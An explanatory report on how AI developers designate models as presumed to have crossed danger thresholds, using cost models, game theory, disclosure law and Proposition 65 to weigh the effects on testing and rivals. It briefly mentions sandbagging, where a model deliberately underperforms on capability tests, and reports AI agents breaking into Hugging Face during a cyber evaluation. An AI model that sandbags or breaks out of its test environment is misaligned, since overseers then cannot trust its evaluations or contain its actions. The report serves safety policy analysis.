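# Precautionary danger designations for AI models and their effects on later models and competitors

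## What it means to assume a model has crossed a danger threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies that name dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and commit to stronger safeguards once one of their models has such an ability. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

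Testing does not always settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. When it doesn't, a company may make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as if it has crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. People disagree about how this practice affects the developer's later models and its competitors.

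### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, which the developer defines in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI sets two thresholds in each field it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the policy, defines High capability as the level that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as the level that could open unprecedented ones. "Severe harm" here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

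| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Apply ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (the entry-level researcher threshold) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Apply ASL-3 security and write a case that it has contained the risks of a model with goals of its own |
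| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Secure the model, and guard against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks from a general goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

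Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under a baseline set of protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described what the higher level, ASL-3, adds. Separate models called classifiers read prompts and answers as they pass and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. Monitoring and a bounty programme help find jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its guardrails. These measures target extended help with weapons work, not single facts such as the formula of sarin. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. For instance, two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such large files out of the company unnoticed.

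These precautions burden both developers and users. Anthropic expected its security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees, and it acknowledged that the classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's newest monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

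### How developers test for a threshold

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic tested models in two stages. It first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing, which meant either a fourfold gain in "effective compute" (an improvement equal to training with four times the computing power) or six months of accumulated improvements in technique. If so, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment. This required it to map the likely ways of causing harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills to carry them out, show that determined researchers could not draw those skills out, and forecast how much results would improve before the next round of testing.

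Drawing out a model's skills during testing is called elicitation, and a negative result is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still know about them. Anthropic therefore committed to testing versions of its models without safety training, and to allowing for the software tools, expert prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that a realistic attacker could use. OpenAI likewise calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, run at the highest settings. Even then, OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better techniques after release. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

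Measuring a threshold directly is hard, so developers often use an easier "rule-out" test instead. It tests for an ability that any model above the threshold would surely have, so a model that fails is safely below the threshold. For the entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic chose a wide range of software engineering tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. A model that cannot do these tasks cannot replace a researcher. OpenAI uses its automated "scalable evaluations" in a similar way. The company sets a score in advance, and its advisers may clear a model that scores below it.

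A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers think a model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold, that every model above it would pass the test, and that 10% of models below it would pass too. A pass then raises the chance to about 71%. But as models improve in general, more of those below the threshold pass. If 90% of them do, a pass raises the chance only from 20% to about 22%.

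### Crossed, not crossed, undetermined

A round of testing can show that a model has crossed the threshold, show that it has not, or leave the question open. Under OpenAI's procedure, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, can make either finding or ask for "deep dive" research, such as laboratory studies and outside evaluations.

Questions about a model's danger often remain open near a threshold because quick tests stop being informative before slower studies have produced results. If a weak model fails a quick test of dangerous capabilities, evaluators can rule out the danger. Once a model passes, they have to show what it would enable people to do. In biology, that means measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with other resources such as the internet. The most direct way is to recruit novices, give some of them the model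 and compare what the two groups achieve in a laboratory.

Anthropic (2026), in its explanation of the third version of its policy, called this situation in biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Automated research is beginning to present the same problem. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level researcher threshold, but added that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

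Loose definitions make it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that OpenAI's High threshold for biology could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If a handful of novices succeeded in a trial, two careful readers could disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, and more data of the same kind would not settle the disagreement.

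### Two routes to a designation

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. It would then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and test the model again to confirm that it did not need the next level of safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a "substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

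OpenAI can also assume that a model has crossed a threshold, but it does so by judgment. Its framework considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and work on safeguards starts early if a model seems likely to cross. OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry while saying it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Outsiders could check Anthropic's conduct by asking whether it had made the showing its policy required, but for OpenAI they have only a decision and a stated reason, with no rule for how much doubt is enough to justify the designation.

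Both policies are changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer includes the company's default. Anthropic instead commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to publish regular risk reports. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Google DeepMind's approach relies less on a designation because the company applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold, as part of its standard development (Google DeepMind, 2025).

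### Why assume instead of finding out

The simplest reason is that good testing takes time. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company found that this pace made its teams prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months. It also disclosed then that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

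Releases have sped up. OpenAI built its automated tests because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A company that finishes a model before it finishes studying the model's dangers can hold it back, release it with ordinary protections, or release it with strong ones. Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended releasing ChatGPT agent with strong protections. In remarks that Fortune (2025) quoted, he granted that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive mitigations. The argument is that leaving out a needed classifier, which could contribute to a catastrophe, would be worse than annoying some biologists with an unnecessary one.

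Testing can itself be dangerous. Proper elicitation requires a version of the model that does not refuse, with good tools and perhaps extra training, which is the version a thief would most want. The evidence for this danger comes mainly from cybersecurity. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation the month before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident as a sign of growing risk from increasingly capable systems. The company's earlier *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments and restricted network access for its forthcoming model Astra, and promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for the riskier evaluations.

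Anthropic gave a different reason for Claude Opus 4. It said that adopting the protections early let it develop, test and refine them before it needed them.

### The dispute

Supporters think the main benefit is practice with safeguards. A company that has to ship a model under strong safeguards must make them work, and can then use them for later models. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, and says the ASL-3 standard proved feasible at reasonable cost. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT agent designation as a practice for other developers to follow, because OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence.

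Critics worry first that developers will test less. Once the safeguards are in place, an expensive study of whether the model needed them has little effect on the release, and the staff who would run it have other work. OpenAI's framework could allow some of this, since it covers deployments that might reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". A report written for one model could therefore narrow the questions OpenAI asks about the next. However, the framework also covers every frontier model planned for external release, and a High designation does not remove the need to test for Critical.

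A designation may show little beyond the company's own caution if models with similar results can get different labels and outsiders cannot check the safeguards. AI Lab Watch noted in its post *ChatGPT Agent* that the system performed similarly to past models such as o3, which OpenAI had released without the High designation. It also called OpenAI's High security standard so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

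Supporters of precautionary designations hope for a race to the top, in which competitors match the safeguards. But a competitor could copy the label while providing weaker protections, or avoid the label to escape the burden of the safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to disclose the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for industry-wide action. A precautionary designation may therefore protect the model it covers without persuading others to act.

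In August 2025 OpenAI designated its model gpt-5-thinking as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", in almost the same words it had used for the agent. A supporter would see a protection being extended to a successor, while a critic could see a ratchet, a change that is easy to make and hard to reverse, with one unproven label based on another. Lasting safeguards alone don't show which view is right, because they would also remain if nobody ever re-examined the designation.

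The better evidence is what a developer does after the designation. The supporters' case would be stronger if the developer gave later models stronger versions of the same safeguards, kept running tests that could overturn the label, and changed the label when the results warranted it. OpenAI, for example, kept testing Astra after announcing on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further evaluations had led it to conclude that the model met the threshold. The critics' case would be stronger if developers tested for a threshold less often or less thoroughly once a model carried the designation, or if they kept labels unchanged regardless of the scores. Competitors should be compared on models with similar test results. Matching safeguards would support the hope of a race to the top, provided the rivals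 adopted them in response to the designation and had not already planned them. Matching labels with weaker protections, or silence from a company whose model scored just as high, would support the critics.

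## What theory predicts for a developer's testing and for its rivals

A developer has a practical reason to test for a threshold only if the result could change what it does next. Economists call the gain from choosing with better information the value of information. Even a perfectly accurate test has zero value in this sense if the developer would apply the same safeguards whatever the result. Critics who worry that developers will test less after a designation rely on this logic, and a rough calculation shows when it holds.

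### What a test is worth to the developer

The following cost model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let T be the cost of testing, S the cost of safeguards and p the chance that the AI model has crossed the threshold. H is the developer's own loss from lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation if it releases an AI model above the threshold without safeguards. Assume the test always gives the right answer and the safeguards prevent all the harm.

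The developer can release the model untested, at an expected cost of pH. It can test the model and add safeguards only if the model has crossed the threshold, at an expected cost of T + pS. Or it can assume the model has crossed and add safeguards without testing, at a cost of S. The cost of testing, T, is 4 in every row of the table.

| Situation | S | p | H | Release untested | Test first | Assume crossed |
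|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model near the threshold | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Later model, safeguards already built | 3 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Next threshold, where the safeguard is a pause | 100 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 34 | 100 |
| The same pause, counting harm to everyone | 100 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 300 | 34 | 100 |

For the first model, the developer still has to build the safeguards, which costs 10. A test costs 4 and has an even chance of showing that they aren't needed, so testing is slightly cheaper on average than assuming they are. By the time of the later model, the developer has working classifiers and security, and applying them costs only 3. A test still costs 4, which is more than it could save however unlikely it is that the model has crossed the threshold, so the developer labels the model and stops testing.

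At the next threshold the safeguard is a pause in development, as it is for OpenAI's Critical level. Releasing the model untested would lose the developer only 12 on average, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Society as a whole would lose 300 on average, so testing first would be by far the best choice for society. The figure of 34 for testing assumes that the developer would pause after a bad result. A developer that counted only its own losses would release the model anyway, because it would lose 40 by releasing and 100 by pausing, and so the test would be worth nothing to it.

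In general, testing is better than assuming the model is dangerous when the cost of testing, T, is less than (1 − p)S, the safeguard spending the developer can expect to avoid. Testing is better than releasing the model untested when T is less than p(H − S), the loss the developer can expect to prevent after paying for safeguards. With the first model's figures, both conditions hold only when safeguards cost between 8 and 32. The developer assumes danger below that range and releases the model untested above it.

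By the same arithmetic, a developer tends to over-label when safeguards are cheap and under-label when they are expensive. A developer that doesn't test will designate a model whenever p is greater than S/H. If safeguards cost 3, it designates any model with more than a 7.5% chance of having crossed the threshold. If it designated many models that each had a 10% chance, about 90% of the labels would be wrong. If designation instead meant a pause costing 100, it wouldn't designate even a model it knew had crossed. If it also had to bear the full harm of 1,000, it would designate any model with more than a 10% chance.

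Over-labelling isn't necessarily wasteful. For the later model, assuming danger is better than testing for society as well as for the developer, unless the safeguards burden people whose losses the developer ignores. Suppose the classifiers block legitimate questions from researchers, who lose another 6 as a result. The total loss from safeguards is then 9, compared with 8.5 from testing first, so testing would be better for society, although the developer has no reason to do it. Test results may also help governments and other developers, who don't pay for them.

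Real tests are less reliable than this one. Suppose a test catches every model above the threshold but also flags some below it. For the first model, testing stops being worthwhile once the test flags more than 20% of the models below the threshold. If it flags 90% of them, as a rule-out test may do once models have generally improved, testing first costs 13.5, while assuming the model is above the threshold costs 10. A developer may therefore stop testing because its tests have become uninformative, not because a designation has made it complacent. Outsiders could tell the difference if the developer published its results or replaced the quick tests with slower, better studies.

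Testing the safeguards is separate from testing whether the model needs them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before safeguards are added and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. If safeguards stopped only 80% of the harm, the later model would still carry an expected loss of 4, more than the safeguards cost. The developer would then have good reason to keep attacking its own classifiers, even after it had lost interest in whether the model needs them.

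The size of T also matters. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on efficient evaluation, reports that single tasks in some benchmarks for AI agents cost hundreds of dollars in computation, and that slow evaluations leave less time to fix problems. It recommends that evaluators stop collecting data once an estimate is precise enough and focus on where uncertainty is greatest. A developer could defend a lapse in testing by arguing that the time saved on a settled label can go to testing the next threshold. But in the cost model, the developer has the least reason to test the next threshold when the safeguard at that threshold is a pause.

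### When a bad result creates obligations

The analysis so far assumes that a test can at worst waste money. But a developer that knows its model is dangerous may be worse off than one that doesn't, because a court or the public will judge it more harshly if something goes wrong. Suppose the developer loses 80 instead of 40 when it causes harm after its own test revealed the danger. At the threshold where the safeguard is a pause, releasing untested still costs it 12, but testing and releasing anyway costs 24 plus the price of the test, so it would refuse the test even if somebody else paid for it.

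People behave like this in experiments, according to research reviewed in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026). In versions of the dictator game, where one person divides money with another, participants use uncertainty about the effects of their choice as an excuse to be selfish while still appearing fair. Broader reviews find that people avoid information that would impose obligations on them. These experiments can't show whether companies with legal departments and safety teams do the same.

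The economics of product safety offers a closer parallel. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure mandatory, a result they call paradoxical. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has found something bad, so the seller does better to test and publish. Under a mandate, buyers assume that a silent seller has no results, so the seller can avoid testing without arousing suspicion. Testing is free in their analysis, so the seller isn't avoiding it to save money.

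Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, added a cost of testing that differs between firms and found that firms learn more about their products when they can withhold bad results. In an invented example of this, a product is equally likely to do its buyer no harm or harm worth 4. The seller earns 9 if buyers know that the product is harmless, 4 if they expect the average harm of 2, and 1 if they know that the harm is 4. Two-thirds of sellers can test at a cost of 2, while the rest would pay far more.

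If disclosure is mandatory, a seller that tests earns 5 on average, or 3 after paying for the test. A seller that doesn't test earns 4, so nobody tests. If disclosure is voluntary, the sellers with cheap tests use them, and the half that get bad results don't publish them. Buyers can't distinguish these sellers from sellers that never tested. They expect harm of 3 from any silent seller, which therefore earns only 2.25. A seller that tests now averages about 3.6 after paying for the test, because it can publish good results and hide bad ones.

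Polinsky and Shavell showed that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more but lets them hide the worst results. Their argument depends on several assumptions that fit AI poorly. They assume that buyers suffer the harm, so bad news reduces sales. But the victims of a biological weapon would mostly be people who had never used the model, and customers might even see a dangerous ability as a sign of quality. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a firm can prove what it found but can't prove that it never tested.

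Their result that voluntary disclosure leads to more testing still holds under negligence, where a firm pays only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, so buyers no longer need to know about the risk and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Strict liability for AI developers would raise H towards the full social harm. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and the harm from the catastrophes these thresholds concern could easily exceed that.

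A safeguards policy, like a disclosure law, can discourage testing if new duties begin only when the developer finds that its model has crossed a threshold, because the developer can avoid those duties by not testing. A precautionary designation removes this incentive, since the developer has already accepted the safeguards and a bad result adds nothing to its obligations. The simple cost model misses this advantage, though a developer with safeguards already in place also has less to gain from testing.

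Legal protection is another way to reduce a developer's loss from a bad test result. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would shield companies from some of the liability for risks they report. They thought that without safe harbours, companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. They also wanted detailed findings to go only to trusted technical bodies, since full publication could help people misuse the models. In the example above, a safe harbour might bring the loss after a bad test back down from 80 to 40. The developer would then have no reason either to avoid testing or to do it.

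### Penalty defaults and other ways to restore testing

A rule can penalize ignorance instead of making knowledge safer. Contract law does this with penalty defaults. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) defines a penalty default as a rule that requires a court to fill a gap in a contract in a way that at least one party dislikes. The threat of that outcome pushes the parties to reveal information when they draft the contract. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, who introduced the idea, illustrated it with an old English rule about carriers. A carrier that delivers late owes only the losses it could have foreseen, so a customer with unusually large losses at stake has to tell the carrier in advance.

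Anthropic's 2025 policy worked in a similar way. Its default of assuming the worst ruled out releasing an untested model without safeguards, so a developer could only test first or accept the designation. Such a default produces information only when safeguards are expensive. At the threshold where the safeguard is a pause, a test costs 4 and saves an expected 70, so testing is clearly worthwhile. When safeguards cost only 3, a test saves an expected 1.5, so the developer accepts the designation instead.

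A penalty default also needs somebody to enforce it. Courts apply penalty defaults to parties who can't change the law, but Anthropic wrote and applied its own default and could amend it. A developer facing a pause would lose 34 on average if it tested under the default, and 12 if it abolished the default and released the model untested. Theory therefore predicts growing pressure to drop a voluntary default as models approach thresholds that would impose large losses. Anthropic has since dropped its default, but not necessarily for this reason, because a default would also be hard to operate if tests no longer gave conclusive results.

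A developer can weaken such a rule without abolishing it by leaving a threshold undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic did this for some capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic planned to assess the risks before defining the thresholds, partly because evidence might show that the stronger standard was unnecessary. This is a reasonable way to deal with a poorly understood danger, but it means that no default applies until the thresholds are defined.

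Developers would have more reason to test if a good result could lead them to remove safeguards. Suppose a good result would let a developer drop safeguards that cost 3 per release for three releases in a row. Assuming the model is dangerous would then cost 9, and testing it would cost 8.5. If the company thought there was only a 50% chance that it would act on a good result, testing would again cost more than assuming. There are reasons to doubt that it would act. A finding that one model is below the threshold is weak evidence about a more capable successor, and an executive who removes a safeguard shortly before an accident will attract more blame than one who keeps an unnecessary safeguard. This difference in blame is one reason a designation could be hard to reverse.

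The next threshold gives a developer a reason to keep testing if its safeguards are expensive but affordable. Suppose the developer could temporarily restrict access to a model at a cost of 20, instead of pausing development at a cost of 100. With p at 0.3 and H at 40, the expected cost is 12 if the developer releases the model untested, 10 if it tests first and 20 if it assumes the model is dangerous. The developer will test voluntarily and comply with a bad result, because restricting access costs less than the expected harm from an open release.

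*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines a restriction of this kind in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a head start to repair flaws before attackers get the same model. In its simulations, public release leads to a race where both sides improve together, while a temporary gap in capability makes society better off. The paper had to rely on another AI model to estimate the capabilities of real models, so its ranking of actual releases is weaker evidence than its general argument. Still, it suggests developers may have useful options between ordinary release and a complete stop.

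Outside audits could push a developer to test its models, but audits that check only whether the developer ran the test could produce a great deal of testing and no additional safety. At the threshold where the safeguard is a pause, an expected penalty slightly above 4 for releasing an untested model would make the developer test. It would then release the model whatever it found, because an expected loss of 40 is still better than the loss of 100 from a pause. Making it pause would require a penalty above 60 for releasing a model known to be above the threshold, and an expected penalty above 22 for not testing.

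Auditors should also care about who designs the test. The economics paper *Test Design* finds that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a social planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for certification. AI developers also choose their own rule-out tests, though they differ from ordinary sellers seeking a certificate of quality because a high score on a test of dangerous capability can oblige them to spend money. Publishing the score, rather than only a pass or fail, lets outsiders see how close a model came to the threshold.

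### How a rival responds to a designation

The incentives change again when a developer considers its competitors. Suppose two developers with similar models each decide whether to make a designation, and safeguards reduce a developer's payoff by 3. A developer that designates alone also loses business worth a to its rival, whose product refuses fewer requests. A developer that abstains alone gains a but loses b because of scrutiny from governments, journalists and its own staff. The table shows one developer's payoff for each combination of choices.

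| | Rival designates | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer designates | −3 | −3 − a |
| Developer abstains | a − b | 0 |

If the rival designates, the developer gets −3 by designating too and a − b by abstaining, so designating is better only if b is greater than a + 3. If a is 2, for example, a scrutiny penalty of 4 is too small and one of 6 is large enough. If the rival abstains, the developer is always better off abstaining too, because designating would mean applying the safeguards and losing customers. Strong scrutiny therefore creates two stable outcomes, one in which both developers designate and one in which neither does, so it can sustain the practice once a developer has started it but gives neither developer a reason to go first.

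That conclusion depends on leaving out the harm a developer might suffer from its own model. If a developer expects to lose 20 from releasing without safeguards, as with the first model in the cost example, it will designate the model regardless of what its rival does, as long as a is less than 17. The first company to designate may be the one with the most to lose from an accident. So two designations a few weeks apart don't show that one company influenced the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers announced in 2025 that they had triggered early warnings or could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Companies with similar models and fears could have done so independently.

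Rivals might also copy the label without the safeguards. If outsiders can't inspect the protections, a rival could announce a designation, make cosmetic changes costing 0.5 and lose no customers. Scrutiny only slightly above 0.5 would then be enough to persuade it to match, so public pressure to designate could spread labels much faster than protection. But a leader that publishes how its safeguards work could reduce a rival's cost of adopting real ones. If that cost fell from 3 to 1, the scrutiny needed for a genuine match would fall by 2.

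Developers have tried to limit the risk of being the only one with strict safeguards. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* criticises a footnote in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or closely approached a threshold without adequate ones. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision with more conditions attached. Such a clause makes leading less risky because the leader can lower its safeguards, but it may also weaken the pressure on the rival to match them. With a at 2 and b at 6, a rival facing a committed leader gets −3 from matching and −4 from abstaining, so it matches. If the rival expects the leader to give up its safeguards and the scrutiny to fade when that happens, its payoff from abstaining rises to 0, so it abstains.

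Outsiders can't easily observe a and b, so insiders' accounts of competitive pressure are useful evidence. Both values can also change. A classifier that blocks few legitimate questions would reduce a, and b probably rises after a public accident.

### Designation as an advertisement

A designation may also attract customers, because saying that a model might help someone build a weapon or break into a protected network implies that it is very capable. A firm can convey quality by making a credible direct claim or by taking actions that influence what buyers believe. Daughety and Reinganum (2015), in *Communicating quality*, point out that economists have usually studied these two methods separately, and argue that firms choose between them. An AI developer could publish its scores or let buyers draw conclusions from the safeguards it was willing to pay for.

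Suppose that a lone designation draws 6 in business from the rival because buyers take it as a sign of ability, while the friction from the safeguards still drives away 2. A developer that designates alone now gains 1 after paying 3 for the safeguards. If its rival has already designated, it gets −3 for matching and −4 for abstaining, even without any scrutiny. Each developer will therefore designate its model regardless of what the other does. Both end up paying 3 for safeguards even though the designation no longer distinguishes them, and this happens whether or not either model is dangerous.

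Buyers may discount the label, because it is informative only if developers of weaker models find it unprofitable. For example, the developer of a capable model might gain 6 from the label because new customers stay, while the developer of a weak model gains 2 because new customers try it and leave. If the safeguards and lost business together cost 5, only the developer of the capable model will designate its model, and buyers can infer from the label that the model is capable. If the total cost falls to 1, both developers will designate their models and the label will mean little. Cheap safeguards therefore make the label less effective as an advertisement, as well as weaker evidence of danger.

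In the advertising case, abstaining is no longer a developer's best reply to a rival that abstains. This requires the label to attract business worth more than a + 3, which seems more plausible for an early designation that gets a lot of attention than for the tenth. A developer that wanted only to advertise would also prefer a label with light safeguards, so advertising would be a less convincing explanation if the developer accepted expensive restrictions on its best customers.

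### Shared harm and repeated choices

Two developers who both abstain lose nothing in the game above, which is unrealistic if an accident with either model would hurt the whole industry. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes a story about two companies negotiating a standard against misuse. Each company does best if it loosens its safeguards while the other stays strict, because it gains profitable customers and still benefits from the other's protections. The second-best outcome for each is that both are strict, the third is that both are loose, and the worst is to be strict alone.

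Adding shared harm to the designation game produces the same ranking of payoffs. Suppose that each unguarded release lowers both developers' payoffs by 2, that a is 2 and that nobody scrutinises the abstainer. A developer's payoff is then 0 if it abstains alone, −3 if both designate, −4 if both abstain and −7 if it designates alone. Each developer abstains whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both designated. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A rule that bound both companies to designate would raise both their payoffs. It would not help them in the earlier version, where the benefits of designation went only to outsiders.

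*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because it lets the first company cut its own safety spending. The two companies work on the same product in sequence, so the result doesn't directly describe competitors, but it does suggest that a developer might rely on protections that others add later.

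Rivals also compete repeatedly, and restraint can benefit them if each can respond to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate, slower than full-speed development. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits permanently. Each firm earns more as its own capabilities grow and less as its rival's do.

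When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, either mutual racing or mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. When it is high, only mutual restraint is an equilibrium. In a simple version of the model, the risk is constant once capabilities are ahead of safety. Suppose profits would grow by 4% a year with both firms at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. Two equally advanced firms are then jointly better off holding back once the risk of disaster exceeds 2% a year. At intermediate risk they may still race, because each expects the other to.

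Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that secretly speeds up gains a larger lead before its rival can react. A precautionary designation announced before release could reduce this problem by letting rivals learn roughly what capabilities the developer has, as they could from OpenAI's statement about Astra in August 2026. However, safety in their model improves on its own, and firms can neither test for a threshold nor buy safeguards, so the results apply better to a pause at a Critical threshold than to classifiers on a released product.

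*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop racing, and the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, neither ever stops. With a medium amount, they may stop immediately or never. When trust is above an upper cutoff, racing forever becomes less likely but is still possible. At twice that cutoff, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most one in four. When both are supposed to stop together, the strongest temptation is to delay slightly. Competitors of a developer that has made a danger designation could face the same temptation. A rival might agree that safeguards are necessary and still release its model a few weeks before they are ready.

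In these models, it matters a great deal who bears the harm. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company earns more in every round by developing unsafely, whatever the other company does, and the company that makes the most progress wins a prize of 100. But unsafe rounds also add to a company's risk of losing everything it has earned. The company itself bears this harm, like H in the cost model, so it can have reason to develop safely even if it cares only about itself and expects no cooperation.

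One lab's caution achieves much less when all labs share the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), competing labs divide their computing power between research and other uses, and adding more labs strengthens the incentive to race. The risk is 75% when labs race. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its resources to safety reduces the risk to 53.6%, while coordination on speed reduces it to 4.1%. A voluntary pledge on speed achieves little in this model unless it binds every lab. These percentages depend on the paper's parameters, including an assumption that racing labs use half their computing power for research, and they don't measure the misuse that classifiers are meant to prevent. But if the main danger comes from the pace of development, a designation that adds safeguards to a product without slowing development would address only a small part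 of it.

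## What presumed-hazard rules did in other regulated fields

Regulators of toxic chemicals have long had to act on hazards they couldn't measure, and some presumed a hazard until somebody showed otherwise. Two American examples have decades of records. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, makes businesses warn people about exposure to listed chemicals unless the exposure is insignificant. Where the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lacks data on a chemical, it uses cautious assumptions, called defaults, until it has good enough data to replace them.

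### Proposition 65 and the cost of finding out

California's list covers more than 850 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or reproductive harm, according to Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*. A business has to warn people if its product exposes them to a significant amount of a listed chemical, but not merely because the product contains one. Under the statute, printed in Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018), a business that is sued has to prove that it qualifies for an exemption from the warning rule. For a carcinogen, it must show that a lifetime of exposure at the level in question would pose no significant risk. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it must show that exposure at 1,000 times that level would have no observable effect.

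Courts have enforced this burden strictly. The group Consumer Cause sued SmileCare, a dental company, and admitted that it had no evidence of exposure high enough to require a warning. The court still required SmileCare to prove the exposure level with credible scientific data, according to Mondaq's *Summary Judgement for Proposition 65 Defendants Remains Difficult*. A dissenting judge objected that the science is so expensive that most defendants would settle even meritless lawsuits. Defendants who lose may have to pay civil penalties and the plaintiff's legal fees.

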